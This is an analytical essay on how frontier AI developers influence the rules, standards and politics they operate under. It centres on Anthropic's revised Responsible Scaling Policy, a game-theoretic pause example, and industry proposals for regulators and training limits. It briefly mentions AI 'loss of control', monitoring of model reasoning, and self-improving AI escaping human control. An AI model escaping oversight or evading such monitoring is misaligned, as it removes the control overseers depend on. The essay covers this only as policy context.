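# How leading AI developers shape the conditions they operate under, and what that means for their safety commitments

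## What it means for a company to shape its environment

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the group clearly includes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, xAI and a few Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are close behind, and many people count them too. Laws tend to define the group more narrowly, usually by the computing power used to train a model or the company's revenue.

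No single one of these companies controls the conditions it works under, from the law on dangerous products to the number of chips the world's factories can make. Business strategists call the political, economic, social and technological conditions outside a firm its macro environment. But the developers also influence these conditions by lobbying over AI bills, helping to write technical standards, publishing research that officials read, signing long contracts for chips and electricity, and spending money on elections. Here, "shaping" means any action by a firm that changes its conditions, whether the public gains or loses.

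Shaping matters for safety because it can affect the commitments in a company's safety framework. Most frontier developers have published such a framework, a policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do about them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks vary in strictness but share the same basic elements. The company lists the dangerous capabilities, typically help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which some duty begins, and describes how it will test whether a new model has reached one. It also specifies who in the company decides on release and what precautions each threshold triggers, such as tighter security against theft of the model or a block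 on certain kinds of answer. Some frameworks also contain conditional commitments, promises that apply or lapse depending on what competitors or governments do. A company that can affect what governments do therefore has some influence over whether those promises apply.

### Adapting to conditions, or negotiating them

Business students mostly learn to think of a firm as reacting to its environment. In OpenStax's *A Firm's External Macro Environment*, part of a management textbook, a firm must "confront, adapt to, take advantage of, and defend itself against" what happens around it. The standard tool is PEST analysis, which Francis Aguilar devised in 1967 and later writers extended to PESTEL by adding environmental and legal factors. Managers note the trends under each heading, estimate their effect on the business, and adjust their plans. At an AI company, a pending bill would go under "political",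 the price of chips under "economic", worry about jobs under "social", and a rival's new training method under "technological".

OpenStax describes the external factors that affect a company as "generally beyond its direct control". Virginia Tech's *Evaluating the General Environment* more formally separates factors that a firm can readily affect from those largely beyond its influence, and only the latter make up the "general environment" that executives are supposed to track. This is sensible advice for a small manufacturer, but it is hard to apply to a company whose staff help to draft the definitions in a statute, because the law is then partly within the company's influence and partly beyond it.

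Organization theorists had doubts about this picture long before there was an AI industry. Richard Cyert and James March wrote in 1963 that firms "devise and negotiate an environment so as to eliminate uncertainty", a passage quoted in *Strategic management of uncertainty*, a later review of the subject. Five years earlier, March and Herbert Simon had treated uncertainty as something a firm handles internally, by reorganizing itself. The review suggests that the internal approach may have caught on because researchers find internal factors easier to measure. It also points out that firms sometimes want more uncertainty, provided that it falls on others. It gives the example of pharmaceutical companies that patented their mistakes so that competitors would misjudge where their products were heading.

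John Child made the argument political in 1972. He argued that the people who hold power in an organization make "strategic choices", which include "the manipulation of environmental features" and the standards by which the organization will judge its own performance. Those standards are important to his argument because theorists of the time held that a firm had to fit its surroundings or perform badly. As Astley and Van de Ven (1983) explain in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, Child accepted that a bad fit could hurt performance, but replied that managers still decide how much performance to give up for other goals. So when an executive says the market left no choice, the constraint may be real, but the company probably also decided how much market share it was willing to lose.

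The psychologist Karl Weick went further with his account of "enactment", which Astley and Van de Ven quote, in which managers "construct, rearrange, single out, and demolish many 'objective' features of their surroundings". The strongest version of the idea, which Managing Research Library summarizes from a 1985 article, seems to go too far. It replaces the concrete environment entirely with a largely symbolic world made by the people in it. *Strategic management of uncertainty* offers a good counterexample: the Swiss watchmakers did not see digital watches coming and still suffered badly from them. An export ban on chips would likewise bind an AI company whose managers had never heard of it. A more modest point about categories still holds. Terms like "frontier model" or "catastrophic risk" had no settled meaning before people began to use them, and AI companies were among the earliest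 and most active users.

The most practical version of the challenge is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace its core to the idea that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. Two companies can have this kind of power over each other. General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, which had few rivals able to supply them in volume, and Fisher needed General Motors because nobody else bought as many.

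Managers who dislike being dependent have several remedies, which Davis and Cobb order by how much each constrains the firm. Finding a second supplier constrains it little. Joining a trade association constrains it slightly more, and an alliance or joint venture more again. Offering the other party a seat on the board gives away some control, and a merger constrains the firm most. Firms can also turn to politics. EBSCO's *Resource dependence theory (RDT)* includes political action among Pfeffer and Salancik's five options, and Stanford Graduate School of Business's page on *The External Control of Organizations* also describes organizations that try to change their environments by political means. Davis and Cobb give the example of a large real estate company in Michigan that faced a hostile takeover from another state. It went to the state legislature, which passed a law to stop the bid.

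The theory has been enormously popular, but the evidence for it is weaker than that popularity suggests. Davis and Cobb note that the early studies found correlations across whole industries, which may not hold for individual firms. According to the 1978 book, competitors share directors more often in concentrated industries. Yet American law has barred competitors from sharing directors since 1914. The apparent overlap most likely came from crude industry categories, one of which grouped drug companies with makers of paint and perfume. So the theory is a good guide to what a firm might try, but not to whether the attempt worked.

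*More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) adds that most later research neglected what may be the theory's most distinctive idea, that a firm's environment consists largely of other organizations with their own agendas. For a frontier developer, these include chip makers, cloud companies, legislators, campaign groups and rival developers, many of which are also trying to shape their environments.

Some theorists reject nearly all of this. In what Astley and Van de Ven call the natural selection view, economic and social forces create niches, firms either happen to fit one or fail, and managers can do little about it. Supporters of this view concede that it works much better for small, powerless organizations than for large ones with political connections. Frontier developers look much more like the second group, although a laboratory with a few dozen researchers and one investor would not have.

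Astley and Van de Ven also relay a distinction from the strategy scholar Richard Rumelt, who observed that a firm can improve its position "without altering the environment itself". A developer does this when it builds its data center in a state with cheap power. If it persuades the state to rewrite the rules for connecting to the grid, it changes the environment for everyone else who wants a connection. Only changing the rules counts as shaping, and much of what companies describe as strategy is just finding a better position.

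### Where developers might have influence

Frontier developers can shape their environment in at least five areas. Legal definitions determine which companies, models and harms a law covers, and developers comment on the drafts. Technical standards turn a vague duty such as "test for serious risks" into a specific procedure, and developers have the most experience with such tests. Research norms determine what scientists study, what they publish and what counts as good evidence, and companies employ many of the leading scientists and own the systems being studied. Compute, the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, limits how fast any developer can progress, and the largest buyers can affect how much of it gets built and who receives it. Public opinion affects which AI issues politicians take up, and developers try to influence it through advertising, interviews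 and campaign money.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose that a legislature drops a strict clause from an AI bill after a developer has lobbied against it. It is tempting to credit, or blame, the developer. To justify that conclusion one has to show four things:

1. The company had an interest in the outcome.
2. It did something to bring the outcome about.
3. The outcome moved in the direction the company wanted.
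4. Without the company's action, the outcome would have been different.

A company's interest in shaping its rules is easy to establish, and much commentary stops there. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because a few large firms gain a lot from favorable rules while each voter loses little. That is a reasonable forecast from a general theory, but it doesn't show what happened to a particular bill. A company's actions are often on record too, in lobbying disclosures and published letters, and anyone can compare two drafts of a law to see what changed.

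The fourth item is hard to establish. The governor may have already disliked the clause, or universities and small firms may also have lobbied against it. Useful evidence would be the company's wording appearing in the final text, an official's account of why the change happened, or a similar bill elsewhere that the company did not try to change and that kept its clause. Often no such evidence exists, and we can say only that the company got what it wanted, for unknown reasons.

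The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a similar standard for claims of regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore define the public interest clearly enough for critics to show the definition wrong. They should also show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately pushed for the move and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

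By this standard, an industry's satisfaction with a rule is weak evidence of capture, because any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) lists reasons other than capture why a decision might match an industry's wishes. For example, officials may be representing voters who depend on the industry, or the public's interest and the industry's may coincide on that point.

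A document that seems to admit industry influence over a regulator may not prove that the influence occurred. Scholars have repeatedly quoted an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney reasoned that such a body would come to see things the railroads' way and could be useful to them. As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter records what one interested lawyer predicted, so it is not direct evidence of what the commission then did.

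Companies can have an interest in a regulatory decision and benefit from it without having improperly influenced it. In 1927, for example, the new Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting, which spared existing stations some new competition. Later writers commonly attributed the decision to quiet pressure from those stations, but Moss and Carpenter, in their *Conclusion* to the same volume, report essentially no evidence of improper influence. The stations had little need to exert any, since every major interest group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, supported the refusal.

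Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express algebraically. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, and C the loss that industry influence causes. Capture is weak while B − K − C stays above the level at which the rule is worth having, and strong once it drops below. Suppose that level is zero and a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If influence causes a loss of 2, the public is still 4 better off with the rule and should want it repaired. If the loss is 7, the public is 1 worse off and would do better to scrap or replace the rule.

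Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture. Companies do much of their persuading in private, so some legal scholars would instead presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts what regulated firms propose. But that presumption would have wrongly counted the radio stations as a case of capture. It seems better to keep requiring proof of intent, while remembering that companies may have influenced an agency even when no one can prove it.

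Influence is also broader than capture, because it doesn't require showing that the public was harmed. A developer that persuades a legislature to require safety incident reports has influenced the law, and may have improved it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of equal length, which gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by flooding them with technical material through public comments. However, the paper does not examine how the comments affected agencies' decisions. In a study it cites of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

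### Four views of developers' influence

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much influence frontier developers have and whether it does good. Some think competition leaves each developer little choice, because a company that held back alone would lose ground to rivals without making anyone safer. Others are more hopeful and think developers make AI safer when they shape the rules, because they know the technology best and can show that a precaution is workable before a law requires it. Critics answer that developers capture the rules meant for them. The economist George Stigler made a similar argument about industries in general in 1971, writing that they usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. Still others think developers' influence is limited, because courts, rival firms and foreign governments push back, and because business tends to get its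 way mainly on questions the public is not watching, as the political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued.

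## The view that competition leaves developers little choice

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards at each threshold its models reached. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and release until they were. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, arguing that a company that holds back alone could make the world less safe. If this is right, even a company that cared only about safety would have to keep racing.

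### Why a lone pause might backfire

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, argues that the total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every developer. One company's model refusing to help terrorists does little good if they can get help from another's. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others carried on without them, the others would overtake it, and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to work for the public benefit, because the most dangerous models would be elsewhere and officials would have less reason to listen to it. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

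The conclusion follows only if rivals are close behind and less careful. A developer with a two-year lead could pause for six months and still be ahead. And if the nearest rival took the same precautions, the public would lose little when that rival took the lead.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited the research organization RAND, which has ranked levels of security against the theft of a trained model. RAND describes the top level, meant to stop the most capable governments, as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

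Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. The company's announcement listed an anti-regulatory political climate among its reasons, but Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. One flaw was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to understate its models' capabilities. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have hurt it badly. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not that capable. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he expected the pressure to grow.

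### A two-developer example

This example uses invented numbers to show what the argument depends on. A careful developer and a less careful rival each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is the careful developer's rating of the outcome for public safety. The second is how good the outcome is for the rival, which mostly wants to win the market. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
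|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer pauses** | 4, 2 | 0, 4 |
| **Careful developer continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 3 |

The rival does better by continuing, whether the careful developer pauses (4 instead of 2) or continues (3 instead of 0). The careful developer can work this out, so it looks only at the right-hand column, where the rival continues. There, pausing gives it 0 and continuing gives it 1, so it continues, even though it would most like both of them to pause. Its payoffs measure only safety, so greed plays no part in its decision.

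People often compare AI races to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would rather hold back together than race together, but each is tempted to cheat. Karnofsky thinks this is the wrong model today, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat one company's pause as an opportunity. In the table, which follows his view, the rival prefers a race (3) to a joint pause (2), so it would refuse a deal even if someone could enforce it. If we swap those two numbers, the rival would welcome an enforceable deal. The difference matters because inspections might be enough to keep an agreement among companies that want one, but only a government could stop a company that doesn't.

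The most important number is the 0 that the careful developer gets for pausing alone, compared with the 1 it gets when both continue. Suppose pausing adds 1, because the company's own models stop adding to the danger, and subtracts 2, because the company loses the research and influence that were making its rival's models safer. That leaves 0. But the pause might also alarm governments into acting, or the rival might slow down once nobody is chasing it. If this adds another 2, pausing alone gives 2 and beats continuing. So pausing alone is worse than continuing only when the lost research and influence outweigh the danger removed plus any good effect on governments and rivals.

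Karnofsky expects that a pause by one company would have little good effect on governments for now, because the evidence is in what he calls a "grey zone", where it doesn't clearly show whether the risk is low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in this zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that the company leading a race is the most credible one to propose a draw.

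These are reasonable predictions, but nobody has tested them, since no leading developer has tried a long pause of this kind. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could become the right choice later, and has a private document on the circumstances that would call for one. He objects to promising one in advance because he doubts that anyone can write down the right conditions.

### What Anthropic changed

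The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company will at least maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which include filters that block dangerous answers, limits on who can get exemptions, and security controls. Several stronger measures are now recommendations for the industry, mainly security good enough to stop hostile governments from stealing a model, which is the second-highest of RAND's security levels. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, but it has promised to follow them in some cases where it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

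Anthropic also added two kinds of public document. In a Risk Report, published every three to six months, it estimates the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic will grade its own progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments". Karnofsky hopes that the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed bosses and poor performance reviews will be enough to make staff take the goals seriously.

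In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of the AI governance research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund examine the changes. They disliked the update at first but later warmed to it. They explain that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if competitors were less careful. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic has not removed any protection already in place.

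Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning because it would have been costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release would not attract as much attention. Williams and Freund are less troubled by this than some other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

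Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when the time came, but by its own account it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for careless competitors, but this would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is the best option.

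But their own criticisms suggest a fourth option. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and made less demanding promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Competition is a poor explanation for leaving these out, because they would hardly slow the company down. Karnofsky's general dislike of rigid commitments explains the omission better, but a company can have that management preference with or without rivals.

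Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that a retreat was under way by July. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic's example caused it, because the same competition could have led all of them to retreat.

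They also point out that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for rules that bind everyone. This criticism grew stronger in October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing proposal. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A company that blames the race on missing rules has an unusually strong reason to ask for strict ones, so a weak draft counts against its argument even if the draft was only an opening offer.

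### Pressure from investors and suppliers

A more pessimistic version of the argument applies the natural selection view of organizations to AI. In this version, a careful developer that would gladly pause if its rivals did too could not stay at the frontier for long. Building the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money and compute. Investors expect a return on the money they provide, and cloud and chip companies expect payment for the compute. A developer that delays a profitable model has less revenue to show its investors, so it raises less money and can afford less compute for its next model. After a few rounds, only companies that put growth first remain at the frontier, whatever their founders intended.

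Several observers describe similar pressure. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) calls the present race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safety rules do.

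This testimony is good evidence that the pressure exists. Karnofsky's account of the old thresholds is stronger evidence, because it comes from someone defending the company and describes how a commercial cost affected a technical judgment. But none of this shows that investors would have abandoned a developer that moved somewhat more slowly. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had just had two profitable quarters in a row, which suggests that it had some room to slow down. Its stock market launch in November raised more than $81 billion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

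Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If this is true, the strict version of the selection argument is wrong, because Anthropic made those sacrifices and still became a leading developer. Amodei is not a neutral source, however. A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, in which investors and suppliers rule out very slow development but leave managers to choose among several faster speeds. John Child made a similar argument about firms in general in 1972.

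### Do developers create the race they cite?

Each developer treats its competitors' speed as outside its control, but they hurry partly because of its own speed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives all developers a reason to loosen their commitments further. In the two-developer example, this is the case where the rival would slow down if nobody were chasing it, so pausing alone can be worthwhile.

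Developers also influence the political climate they cite as a constraint. One LessWrong commenter complained that Karnofsky treated political will as something that happens to Anthropic, when its leaders could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Elsewhere in the discussion, Karnofsky wrote that he had seen roughly no appetite for regulation to slow AI down immediately. Both may be right, since a company can influence public opinion without being able to reverse it.

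The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, took the objection to a much wider audience on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The signers accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good.

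The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Constantin (2026) observed in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers rarely agree about AI. Leaders of the campaign group PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

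The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is fair as far as future safeguards go, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change publicly and Karnofsky defended it at length. The statement also leaves open the central question of whether other developers would slow down if Anthropic did, and a coalition that includes both PauseAI and Verdon could hardly have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead.

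The closest Anthropic has come to a reply is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same month (Amodei, 2026). Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also says that a leading company is better able to pull others toward better practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the trade-off has been worth making. That judgment depends on how much the company's influence improves safety and how much its lead speeds up development, and he has a large financial interest in the answer.

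Amodei now wants the industry to slow down. In September, he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic took the first alone, by promising outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step is common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Both need other people's agreement, and he warns that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. If they meant it, at least some of Anthropic's rivals would rather slow down together than race, and the main obstacle is trust. But praising a proposal doesn't commit a company to it, so even a company that expected the plan to fail could have praised it.

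## The view that shaping the rules makes AI safer

Amodei's plan to slow the whole industry assumes that one company can change what its rivals do. Anthropic hoped to do this when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. It wanted other developers to write similar policies and governments to turn them into law. People who hold this view accept that a developer may fall behind if it holds back alone, but they think it can also change the standard that all developers have to meet.

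### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic calls this process a "race to the top" because it gives companies reasons to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It begins when one developer adopts a precaution and publishes the details. Its rivals can then copy it more cheaply, and customers, recruits and journalists can ask why they haven't. Once several companies have adopted it, legislators can require it of everyone, and the industry can't easily call it unworkable. The law also removes the first developer's disadvantage, because rivals can no longer save money by skipping the precaution.

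Anthropic built filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, found the cost reasonable, and reports that some other developers have since built similar ones. Officials who want to require such filters can now look at working systems instead of arguing about forecasts.

A company can also promise to adopt better safeguards when its rivals do. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this promise and want other developers to copy it. The cost condition weakens the promise, though, because competition discourages expensive safeguards most.

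### From one company's policy to the law

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic takes credit for encouraging both. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with a similar framework, and they write that many modeled theirs on Anthropic's.

OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's and had the same basic design of thresholds and safeguards, which fits that account. But the two companies could have drawn on common sources. METR was recommending such policies to developers in general, and several developers had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models for serious risks. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists those promises among the building blocks of today's rules. OpenAI would probably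 have written some policy on these risks anyway, so Anthropic's example more plausibly explains the framework's form and timing than its existence.

Copying is harder to show for most of the other nine. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month, and the deadline explains this better than a wish to match Anthropic does. But the Seoul pledge called for thresholds and matching safeguards, so Anthropic's design may have reached these companies through governments.

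Three sets of rules followed. In July 2025, the EU published its Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's governor signed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. All three ask the largest developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The case that legislators copied developers is strongest for this requirement, because companies had invented this kind of document only two years earlier and legislators had about a dozen examples to read. Amodei also writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and, in 2026, a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

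Nobody can show what legislators would have done without the frameworks. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so its interest in regulation did not depend on Anthropic's example. The frameworks may have made it possible to pass a law, or they may have led politicians to choose a milder one than they otherwise would have.

The law has begun to shape company policy in turn. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document alongside its Preparedness Framework, to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU Code. The new framework covers "harmful manipulation", one of the EU Code's categories. Under "loss of control" it includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, the same crimes SB 53 lists. Shared wording like this is much better evidence of influence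 than the fact that one document came after another.

### What developers asked of governments in 2026

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Transparency laws would have companies disclose their tests and report incidents, and legislators could later use that evidence to write precise rules.

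In his June essay, he argues that it is time for those rules. He sees Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed officials in Washington, as the clearest sign. He wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or authorized private testers would examine every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

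In *Democratic Governance*, published eight days earlier, on June 2, OpenAI asks Congress to adopt the common core of the state laws, add federal testing, and then override state laws on the same risks, a sequence it calls "reverse federalism". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, would examine the most capable ones before release, but it could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if the office missed its deadline. In a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would constrain developers least when the office was busiest. Khan also warns that Congress might override the state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

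Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, made their own proposals in July. Altman wants a US-led international forum that would set AI standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a standards body like FINRA, which the US brokerage industry funds and federal officials oversee. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

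Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported that Altman, Elon Musk and others praised Hassabis's plan, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". The companies still disagree about who could stop a release. Amodei would give the government that power from the start, Hassabis would begin with voluntary tests, and OpenAI's June paper would not give the federal evaluator that power.

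This partial agreement may partly be another race to the top, and Amodei finds it "encouraging to see our peers come around" to positions that Anthropic already held. But those peers had also watched AI become much more dangerous. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), announced support in September for four California bills, including some the company had not endorsed before. He gave a recent jump in capabilities as the reason.

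It is also unclear who influenced whom over the FINRA idea. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same model (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Officials could hardly have developed it from the essay that quickly, but Hassabis had already discussed his plan with the administration (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He may have given officials the idea or picked it up from them.

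### Proposals for slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. In September OpenAI called for shared standards on when to slow or stop development, and in November it published a proposal.

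OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went first, on November 22. He suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, taken before the later stages of training. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

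*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.69 means that a model's prediction of the next fragment of text is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

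Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman did reveal that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI was still a leading developer in November, so that pause, at least, did not make it lose its place.

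Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own losses, but he warned that the companies' scores are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim had raised the related problem that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per piece and would make Anthropic look closer to a limit than it is.

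Kaplan also objected that limiting the first stage of training would push companies toward reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. He thinks this may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of capability and o1 scores 142.5 because of what OpenAI did after the first stage.

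### Why regulators might need developers

This exchange supports the main argument for letting developers help write the rules, which is that they know things regulators don't. If a legislature had set a legal limit on loss, companies could have stayed under it and still built far more capable models. It took a rival developer to publish the figures that show this.

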